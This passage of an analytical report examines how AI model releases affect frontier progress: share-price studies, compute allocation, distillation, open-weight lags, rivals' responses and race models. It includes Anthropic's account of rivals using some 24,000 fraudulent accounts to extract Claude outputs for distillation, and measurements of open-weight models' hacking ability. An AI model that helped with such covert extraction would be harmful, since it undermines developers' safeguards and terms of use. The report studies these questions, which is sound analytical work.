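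If releases attract capital, share prices might show it. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied how shares moved around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. They began with data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers use several hundred models. From the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users they built a single measure of growth in AI use. They then estimated how closely each company's shares followed it:

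$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta^M_i\, r_{M,t} + \beta^{AI}_i f_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in week $t$, $r_{M,t}$ is the return on the whole market, and $f_t$ is the growth in AI use. Shares in a company with a high $\beta^{AI}$ tend to return more than the market alone would predict in weeks when AI use grows quickly. The paper estimates $\beta^{AI}$ over 13-week periods, sorts companies into five groups by that estimate, and compares the top group with the bottom one from five trading days before each release to ten after.

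The top group's shares returned 1.7 percentage points more than the bottom group's from the day of a frontier developer's release to five trading days later. After adjustment for six common patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, the gap fell to 0.9 points and was significant only at the 10% level. Over the longer period the gap reached about 3.5 points, but part of it appeared before the release. Investors may have expected the launch, or something else may have moved the shares. Other developers' releases had a weaker effect.

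Overlap between releases makes even this result less certain. The 29 periods of 16 trading days add up to 464 days, and the sample has only about 540, so many of the periods must share days or lie close together. They are therefore not 29 independent tests. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which examines US government bond yields around model releases, uses a regression to separate the effects of overlapping events.

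The study of share returns is also weak evidence about funding for AI research, because most of the companies with high exposure don't do that research. Retailers had the highest average exposure, technology companies averaged close to zero, and the chip designer AMD was among the most negative. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time. The result suggests that investors changed their minds about which businesses AI will help or hurt. A higher share price gives a company more cash only if it sells new shares or borrows more cheaply.

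Investors can also misjudge how a release will affect demand for compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported very low training costs. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, apparently because investors expected developers to need fewer chips. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that demand for AI chips did not decline in the next eighteen months. He also warns that company earnings reports came out over the same days, so one cannot attribute the whole fall to R1.

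### What customers take from research

Products also compete with research for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% went to serving paying customers and about 7% to free users, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, up to 44% went to serving paying customers. These shares are partly estimates, and they are shares of costs, which may not match shares of chip-hours. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, so comparable accounts are not public.

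Anthropic says that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It still kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use. AI Futures Project suggests reserving at least 70% for outside customers, which would roughly reverse this split.

A simple calculation shows when a product helps research on balance. The change in research compute is

$$\Delta R = \frac{\varphi M}{p} - D$$

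$D$ is the cost of the compute diverted from researchers to customers. $M$ is the money the product brings in, including any investment it attracts, after subtracting partner fees, marketing and any compute bought specially for customers. $\varphi$ is the share of $M$ that the developer spends on research compute, and $p$ is the price of new compute relative to the compute it replaces. The product is a net gain for research if $\Delta R$ is positive.

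Anthropic's accounts allow a rough worst-case estimate for its products as a whole. This assumes that researchers would otherwise have had every chip that served a paying customer, and it ignores outside investment. For the first half of 2026, $D$ is then $2.38 billion and $M$ is about $13.1 billion. The products were a net gain if Anthropic put more than 18% of $M$ into research compute, or more than 36% if new compute cost twice as much. It spent at least $5.9 billion, or 45% of $M$, on research, training and internal use.

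The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a $D$ of $1.02 billion and an $M$ of only $1.04 billion. Under the worst-case assumption, Claude needed outside investment in that period to be a net gain for research. Serving customers became worthwhile without that investment only when revenue grew much faster than the cost of serving them.

The result for a single release can be much worse than this average, because sales that replace those of the developer's older models don't count. A successful release can also slow a developer's research at first and speed it up later, because customers use chips from launch day but the money they pay may not buy new ones for a year. Estimates for the field as a whole also have to subtract the revenue rivals lose when their customers switch.

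A product can attract capital even when its developer cannot serve everyone who wants it. Taboga reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded what the company could serve, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Moonshot was turning away revenue because it could not, or would not, allocate more chips to serving customers. It is unknown whether it had already moved some chips from research. The release still seems to have helped Moonshot with investors. Within days, it was reportedly pursuing a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

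The balance could also change if demand weakens. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic has to pay for much of its future compute whether or not it uses it, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, about a quarter more than even the October run rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay if its products are close to saturating their market. At first, weaker demand might leave more compute for research, because chips that customers no longer need could run experiments for as long as Anthropic could afford them.

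## What rivals learn from a released product

A rival can learn from a product without paying for the research behind it. Economists call this a spillover. The rival may buy a subscription, but that costs almost nothing compared with what the developer spent working out how to build the model.

Some knowledge reaches rivals without a product release, because researchers gossip and take what they know with them when they change employers. This would continue if every developer stopped selling models, so it doesn't count towards the acceleration that a release causes.

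### Proof that it can be done, and hints about how

The simplest thing a rival can learn is that a method works. Most research ideas fail, and an untested one competes with safer projects for chips and staff. Once a developer has shown a result, others know that it can be done and roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after the first had done it.

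A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team worked from DeepMind's results and a broad outline of the design. It didn't know the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published only on the day the team's own paper came out. The academic system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Announcing a breakthrough without releasing the model therefore shows rivals that it is possible, much as a release would.

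A released product also gives rivals hints about how the developer built it. For example, Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters (adjustable internal numbers) than the models they derive from. Rivals can learn which skills improved, and by how much, from system cards, which are documents developers publish on how they tested a new model.

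Prices are harder to interpret, because a low one can reflect an efficient model or a seller willing to lose money. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1 was an exception because anyone could download and run it. As Taboga points out, the cost of renting chips therefore limited what sellers could charge for it. Rivals could measure that cost themselves.

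Some analysts compare the phrases that different models overuse to look for clues about whose output each was trained on, and draw family trees from the results. On one reading, DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

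### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025. R1 was the first open-weight model to match several benchmark scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, so *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap between them at 4.3 months. Open-weight models had taken much longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before one of them, Meta's Llama-3-405B, did so on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

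The 4.3-month gap between o1 and R1 does not measure how long DeepSeek needed to copy o1. OpenAI had probably finished its model some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI's internal frontier than 4.3 months. DeepSeek may also have been working on something similar already. Epoch AI credits it with its own algorithms, including a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, so R1's abilities need not all come from OpenAI.

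The full version of o1 makes this more likely. OpenAI released it on 5 December, 46 days before R1, yet Taboga finds the two broadly level on mathematics and science. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have learned to match the full o1 by studying it in that time. If it learned from OpenAI's product, it learned mainly from the September preview.

Other developers also had reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped developer needed little more than to know that the method worked. OpenAI would have revealed that by publishing o1's test scores, even without selling access to the model.

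R1's release revealed much more. Anyone could download its weights, and it showed users the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual at the time. Both features made R1 useful for training other models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original, strict sense the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token $v$. Training then reduces

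$$L = -\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer usually sees only the text that the teacher wrote, so a rival has to train its student to predict that text token by token. This carries less information per token, but people now call it distillation too.

It can work with little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. The results show how much of the teacher's ability survives at each size:

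| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (broader mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

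The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. A developer that reports only the tests on which distillation works best can make its model look closer in ability to the original than it is.

The most detailed public claims about large-scale distillation by rivals come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the three developers broke its terms of service.

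Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, this is unusually direct evidence that a rival used a particular release to train its own model, though it doesn't show how much the rival's model improved.

Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and uses the same evidence to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. It based its attributions on technical data from the accounts and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Taboga calls the claims contested and notes that no court or other neutral body has ruled on them. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3.

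If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, 10 million exchanges would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give a developer the results of several times as much compute across a broad range of skills. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

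Long tasks are harder to copy. A student that learns from the teacher's successful work sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Taboga gives a simple formula. If the student has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

An agent with a 1% risk of going off course at each step has about a 10% chance of doing so within ten steps and a 63% chance within a hundred. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at getting back on course, so a rival that wants a good agent probably still has to do this training itself. Sellers can also hide or summarise a model's reasoning, which is the most useful part of its output for training a student model, or sell their strongest model only to chosen customers.

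### How far behind the followers are

Distance from the frontier is easiest to measure for open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag between that date and the day in question was four months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

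The test sets a low bar for catching up, since an open-weight model only has to beat the older record-holder in at least 5% of the simulated re-runs of the index. If it must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suggests a similar lag, since it equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

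The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* estimates it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training towards the public tests, deliberately or not. Some of the difference may also arise because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and those providers sometimes run the models badly.

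In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated company network that required a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

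| Measure | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, lenient test | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, lenient test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
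| Hacking, AISI | Models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general measures show the gap growing since R1, while AISI's shows it narrowing. AISI's result does not cover whether open-weight models can match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the newest estimate, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

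None of these lags measures spillovers directly, because followers with smaller budgets would trail the leaders even if they learned nothing from them. Still, a lag of four to seven months leaves little time to rediscover everything independently, since Epoch AI assumes that a new training run alone takes about three months. Either knowledge spreads quickly or the followers are already working on the same ideas when the leader's model comes out.

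### Rivals' research tools

A rival can also pay to use a released model to help train its own. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that such grades can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. The rival's model then learns from grades on its own attempts, which avoids some of the problems with copying another model's finished answers.

Writing code is the more ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote essentially all the code for *How far behind are open models* and made the first decisions about which data to include. The human authors then checked those decisions and sometimes overruled them. The project analyses AI models and doesn't train them, but developers do a great deal of similar work. How much a team gains depends on what slows it down. If coding takes a third of a project's time and the model halves the coding time, the project takes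 a sixth less time overall. A team that spends most of its time waiting for chips gains less.

Evidence on what rivals gain this way is thin. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But Codex is OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI's staff can use its models without a public release. A developer with an equally good internal model gains little from buying a competitor's, and the benefit is greatest for developers that are further behind.

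### What the seller learns from users

Developers also learn from their own products. Users bring tasks that the developer didn't think of, correct wrong answers, and abandon conversations that go badly. The developer can turn records of these interactions into new tests and training examples. The gain stays with the company that did the work, so it isn't a spillover, but it can speed up progress just as a spillover can.

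Taboga argues that rivals cannot easily buy or replicate user data. Anthropic has extensive records of how businesses use Claude, and OpenAI uses preferences from its many subscribers in post-training. *How far behind are open models* suggests that feedback from real use puts closed models further ahead on practical work than benchmarks show, but labels this as speculation. Neither work estimates how much sooner the next model arrives because of user data. A rival that distils the product may also obtain some of what the model learned from its users.

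### Whether the frontier itself moves

A rival can close the gap with the leader without advancing the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why leaders can stay ahead even as their earlier achievements become cheap to match. Better chips and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

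A simple version of the model makes performance $P$ depend on spending $I$ and efficiency $E$:

$$P = k \log(E I)$$

If $E$ doubles for everyone, the cost of reaching any given level of capability halves, but a leader who spends ten times as much as a follower keeps the same lead. If only the follower's efficiency improves, because the leader already knew the method, the follower gains ground and the frontier does not move. If distillation tripled the follower's compute efficiency, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model and do not test it on data. They expect leaders to lose their advantage gradually on tasks where further improvement stops being useful, such as reading handwritten digits.

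Studies of other industries find large spillovers between firms, but not large enough to replace a leader's resources. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase, which is far beyond what the estimate can support, the firm's value would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The comparison with AI is loose because the estimate relates market value to total research spending, rather than capability to the release of one product. Unlike most products, an AI model can also be used to produce training material for a competing one, which could make spillovers larger than in most industries. However, the need for scarce chips limits what a follower can do with what it learns.

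Spillovers can raise the frontier when they reach someone with the resources to go further, as seems to have happened with reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI record from OpenAI's o1 on 31 March 2025, scoring 144.6 to o1's 142.7 in Epoch AI's table, a lead well within the margin of error. OpenAI regained the record 16 days later with o3. But OpenAI had already announced o3 the previous December, so Google advanced the public frontier but may not have advanced the frontier that includes unreleased models.

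Leaders can also learn from followers by reading their published research and studying their open-weight models. If a follower uses what it learned from OpenAI to find something new, OpenAI may build on that discovery with far more compute. A release that helps followers could accelerate the frontier in this way, although Epoch AI notes that the most important innovations, including reasoning models, have mostly come from the developers with the most compute.

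A close follower also threatens the leader's sales. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The leader can respond by releasing a better model sooner, which would speed up frontier progress. Or it can decide that research is less profitable when others can copy the results, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described.

So far followers have taken market share without shrinking the leaders' business. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, even though their traffic there grew nearly fortyfold. Most of Claude's users don't go through OpenRouter, so the loss of share may be smaller elsewhere.

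## How rivals respond to a release

A competitor can launch a model it has already finished sooner than it had planned. It can move staff and chips from other projects to the product under threat. Or it can put more into research overall, by hiring, by buying compute or by leaving less of it for customers. People call all of this racing, but an early launch affects capabilities much less than the other two responses do. A model reaches the public on the date

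$$t_{\text{launch}} = t_{\text{finished}} + w$$

where $w$ is the time the developer keeps the finished model to itself. An early launch shortens $w$ and leaves $t_{\text{finished}}$ alone. The internal frontier stays where it was, and later capabilities arrive no sooner, unless the earlier sales or the earlier look at the model help someone. The gain is also limited, because $w$ is typically weeks to months and cannot fall below zero. A developer that cuts it from eight weeks to two brings its launches forward by six weeks, and can't do so again.

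A developer can finish later models sooner only by redirecting resources or adding more. Redirecting staff from long-term research, however, can delay those models.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google soon declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over the threat to its search business. Grant and Metz of the *New York Times*, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference the following May.

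Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The Bard team grew to several hundred people. According to The Information, lawyers could now review a new feature within a day, and the team could prepare in a week work that might once have taken three months.

On 20 April Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind. It said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Companies tend to promise such things when they reorganise, and a merger doesn't in itself add researchers or chips. It could still speed up research if the groups had been duplicating each other's work.

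Pichai said in a 2025 interview that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). It is unclear which date he was counting from. If he meant ChatGPT's launch, Bard came out roughly when it would have anyway.

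Pichai was also talking about a product. Google already had PaLM, an unreleased model roughly as strong as the one behind ChatGPT, so Bard's launch date is weak evidence that ChatGPT affected capabilities. The reassignments and the merger are better evidence, because they changed what Google's researchers worked on. But the staff who moved to products in early 2023 may have left research that would have mattered more for later models.

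### Rivals after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025. Some of the responses Taboga describes came months later. OpenAI published its open-weight GPT-OSS models on 5 August, 197 days after R1, and Nvidia followed with Nemotron 3 in December. In China, Alibaba released Qwen3 in April, Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax released M2 in October.

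Those gaps are long enough for a developer to plan and train a new model, so R1 could have influenced what these companies built. Taboga compares the American releases to how software companies adapted to free software in earlier decades. Microsoft, for example, eventually supported the free operating system Linux on its cloud service. A company can give away a product whose price a free competitor has driven down and still charge for the services around it.

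This response did little for the frontier. OpenAI designed GPT-OSS to run on modest hardware, including consumer graphics cards, so the compute and staff behind it went to models well short of the company's best. R1 could still have sped up frontier research by frightening the leading companies into spending more, but the spending totals don't show how much it added. Spending was already rising fast before R1, and it kept rising afterward. Nvidia's quarterly revenue went from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

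### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years after Google's code red, OpenAI declared its own. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025, and it topped several rankings. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he also told them to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later.

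Accounts differ on whether OpenAI hurried the GPT-5.2 launch. Sun (2025), in *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, cites a report from The Verge that OpenAI moved the launch up from later in December to the 9th. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that outside companies had been testing the model for several weeks, which means OpenAI had finished it before the code red memo.

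These accounts are compatible. OpenAI may have launched a finished model earlier than planned, by 20 days at most if the original date was in December. The earlier launch could matter to customers, because GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months, so Gemini 3 could have contributed little to its abilities.

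The change in priorities may have slowed OpenAI's longer-term research. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman told teams to pause work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and on the video app Sora. Simo confirmed that ChatGPT was getting more resources. Bloomberg notes that Altman didn't specify which fixes should come first, so the extra effort may have gone into features and speed as much as into stronger models.

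OpenAI also had a financial reason to defend ChatGPT. It had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion, and Keegan suggests that Altman feared the company could not pay for them if its main product lost popularity. A few weeks spent on ChatGPT might therefore have protected years of research. The interruption was also probably short. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman found the damage smaller than he had feared and expected to end the code red in January.

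### Claude Opus 5 after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and went to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so Opus 5 must have been finished or nearly finished when K3 came out.

Some commentators have speculated that American developers keep a reserve of trained models to release whenever a competitor advances. Taboga finds the sequence of releases consistent with such a strategy but stresses that no public evidence confirms it. Developers do hold back finished models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but nobody outside the companies has shown that they choose launch dates in response to rivals.

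K3 was also a limited threat to Anthropic's lead, since it ranked third on the index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's cheaper model, and cost Artificial Analysis 35% less to run through its whole set of tests. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to replace Opus 4.8 quickly, though outsiders couldn't have distinguished a response to K3 from an upgrade already scheduled for late July.

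A strong release can also reduce what rivals spend. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%. Both companies are among Moonshot's closest competitors. Taboga warns that other news hit markets on the same days, including a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. If Moonshot's K3 did cause much of the fall, it made raising money for research more expensive for both companies.

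### Whether launches cluster

When companies release models often, some launches will fall close together by chance. Suppose two developers each release eight models a year on random days. That makes 64 pairs of launches, and the expected number of pairs within $d$ days of each other is

$$E = 64 \times \frac{2d + 1}{365}$$

With five developers there are ten pairings of companies, so the expected number is ten times as high.

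| Distance between launches | Pairs a year, two developers | Chance of at least one | Pairs a year, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.2 | 16% | 1.8 |
| Within three days | 1.2 | 71% | 12 |
| Within eight days | 3.0 | 95% | 30 |

Two developers' releases would have to fall within three days of each other about four times in a year before the timing looked suspicious. Chance alone would produce that many close pairs in fewer than 4% of years.

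A rough comparison of six of the main launches of 2026 provides no evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases cluster, though six is too few to rule it out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Of the nine possible pairs of one OpenAI launch and one Anthropic launch, only Astra and Fable 5.1 were within three days of each other. Random dates over the same 134 days would give about 0.5 such pairs on average, and at least one more than a third of the time. A proper test would need every launch over several years and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a launch, because including minor updates can create clusters.

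The eight-day gap between K3 and Opus 5 is also unremarkable. If Anthropic released eight models a year at random times, it would have a 16% chance of launching one within eight days after any given Moonshot release. If four rivals each released models at that rate, the chance that at least one would launch a model in that window would be about 50%.

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed 17 times between early 2024 and June 2026, and the average and median stays at the top were both about seven weeks. This does not suggest that rivals usually respond at once, which would produce many very short stays and a few long ones, putting the median well below the average. Random timing would give a median of about five weeks. The lead therefore changed slightly more regularly than chance would predict, but with only 17 stays the difference could easily be luck.

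Even clear clustering of releases would be weak evidence of acceleration. Developers may avoid the same holidays and aim for the same conferences. A developer that holds a model back to launch second also produces two releases close together. Even a developer that launches early in response to a rival has only shortened $w$.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models why competitors hurry. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Team $i$ has capability $c_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i - s_i$ wins, and its AI is safe with probability $s_i$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

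Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can let it win and expect $s(1 - e)$. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, and it can then expect about $s - \Delta$. It stays behind only if

$$s(1 - e) \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

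The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if its lead $\Delta$ is larger than the enmity $e$. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. If enmity is 0.4, the risk falls to 50%.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about capabilities. A release gives rivals that information, so it could lead them to cut corners on safety. The model predicts how much safety teams give up, but not how much sooner AI arrives.

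Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, directly models how fast developers race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain, and going faster usually makes a catastrophe more likely because safety research has had less time.

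The developers also compete for a commercial prize. If developer $i$ arrives in month $T_i$, its chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\kappa T_j}}$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075 a month. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, instead of a third.

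Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A group of $N$ developers bound by a common rule accepts the extra month if $V \geq r$, where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. A developer racing on its own account accepts it only if

$$V \geq N r + \kappa (N - 1)\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is $Nr$ because each developer counts only one $N$th of the danger it adds. The second is there because a head start takes the prize from someone else, which is a gain for the winner but not for the group. With three developers, $r$ at 0.25% a month and $\pi$ at one half, a racing developer wants a month's delay to cut the hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule 0.25 points is enough.

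| Scenario in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

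The figures for three racing developers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, assumed a research share of 50%, and chose the value of $\kappa$ at which three developers pick that share. The model's result is that impatience and shared danger could not produce such a fast race without the prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. The prize's share is only 44% if the assumed full-speed risk is 25%.

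In Gan's model, customers receive 45% of the compute when three developers race, but the payoff excludes what they pay, so no developer has a reason to sell anything during the race. Research shares also stay fixed throughout, so developers can't react to a rival's launch. The model therefore gives a reason why competition as a whole might speed up AI development, but it doesn't estimate how much a single release adds.

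The model illustrates how much time extra research might save. A developer that devotes 50% of its compute to research throughout the race finishes about four months earlier than one that devotes 25%. Going from 50% to 51% saves only about three days. Developers in the model respond weakly to a rival's restraint. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%.

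Theorists disagree about whether developers should be able to see each other's progress. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that visibility increases the danger. The difference probably lies in whether cooperation is possible. Developers who are trying to keep to a slower pace need to see that the others are doing so, but if they are racing, seeing a close rival makes them take more risks.

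### Evidence on haste

In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) examined whether smaller developers are rewarded for releasing models quickly. They studied 66,935 models that people had adapted from 805 popular 2024 models and shared on Hugging Face, a site for AI models. For each adaptation, they recorded how long after the original it came out, how many other adaptations of the same original came out that week, and how many "likes" it had received by February 2026.

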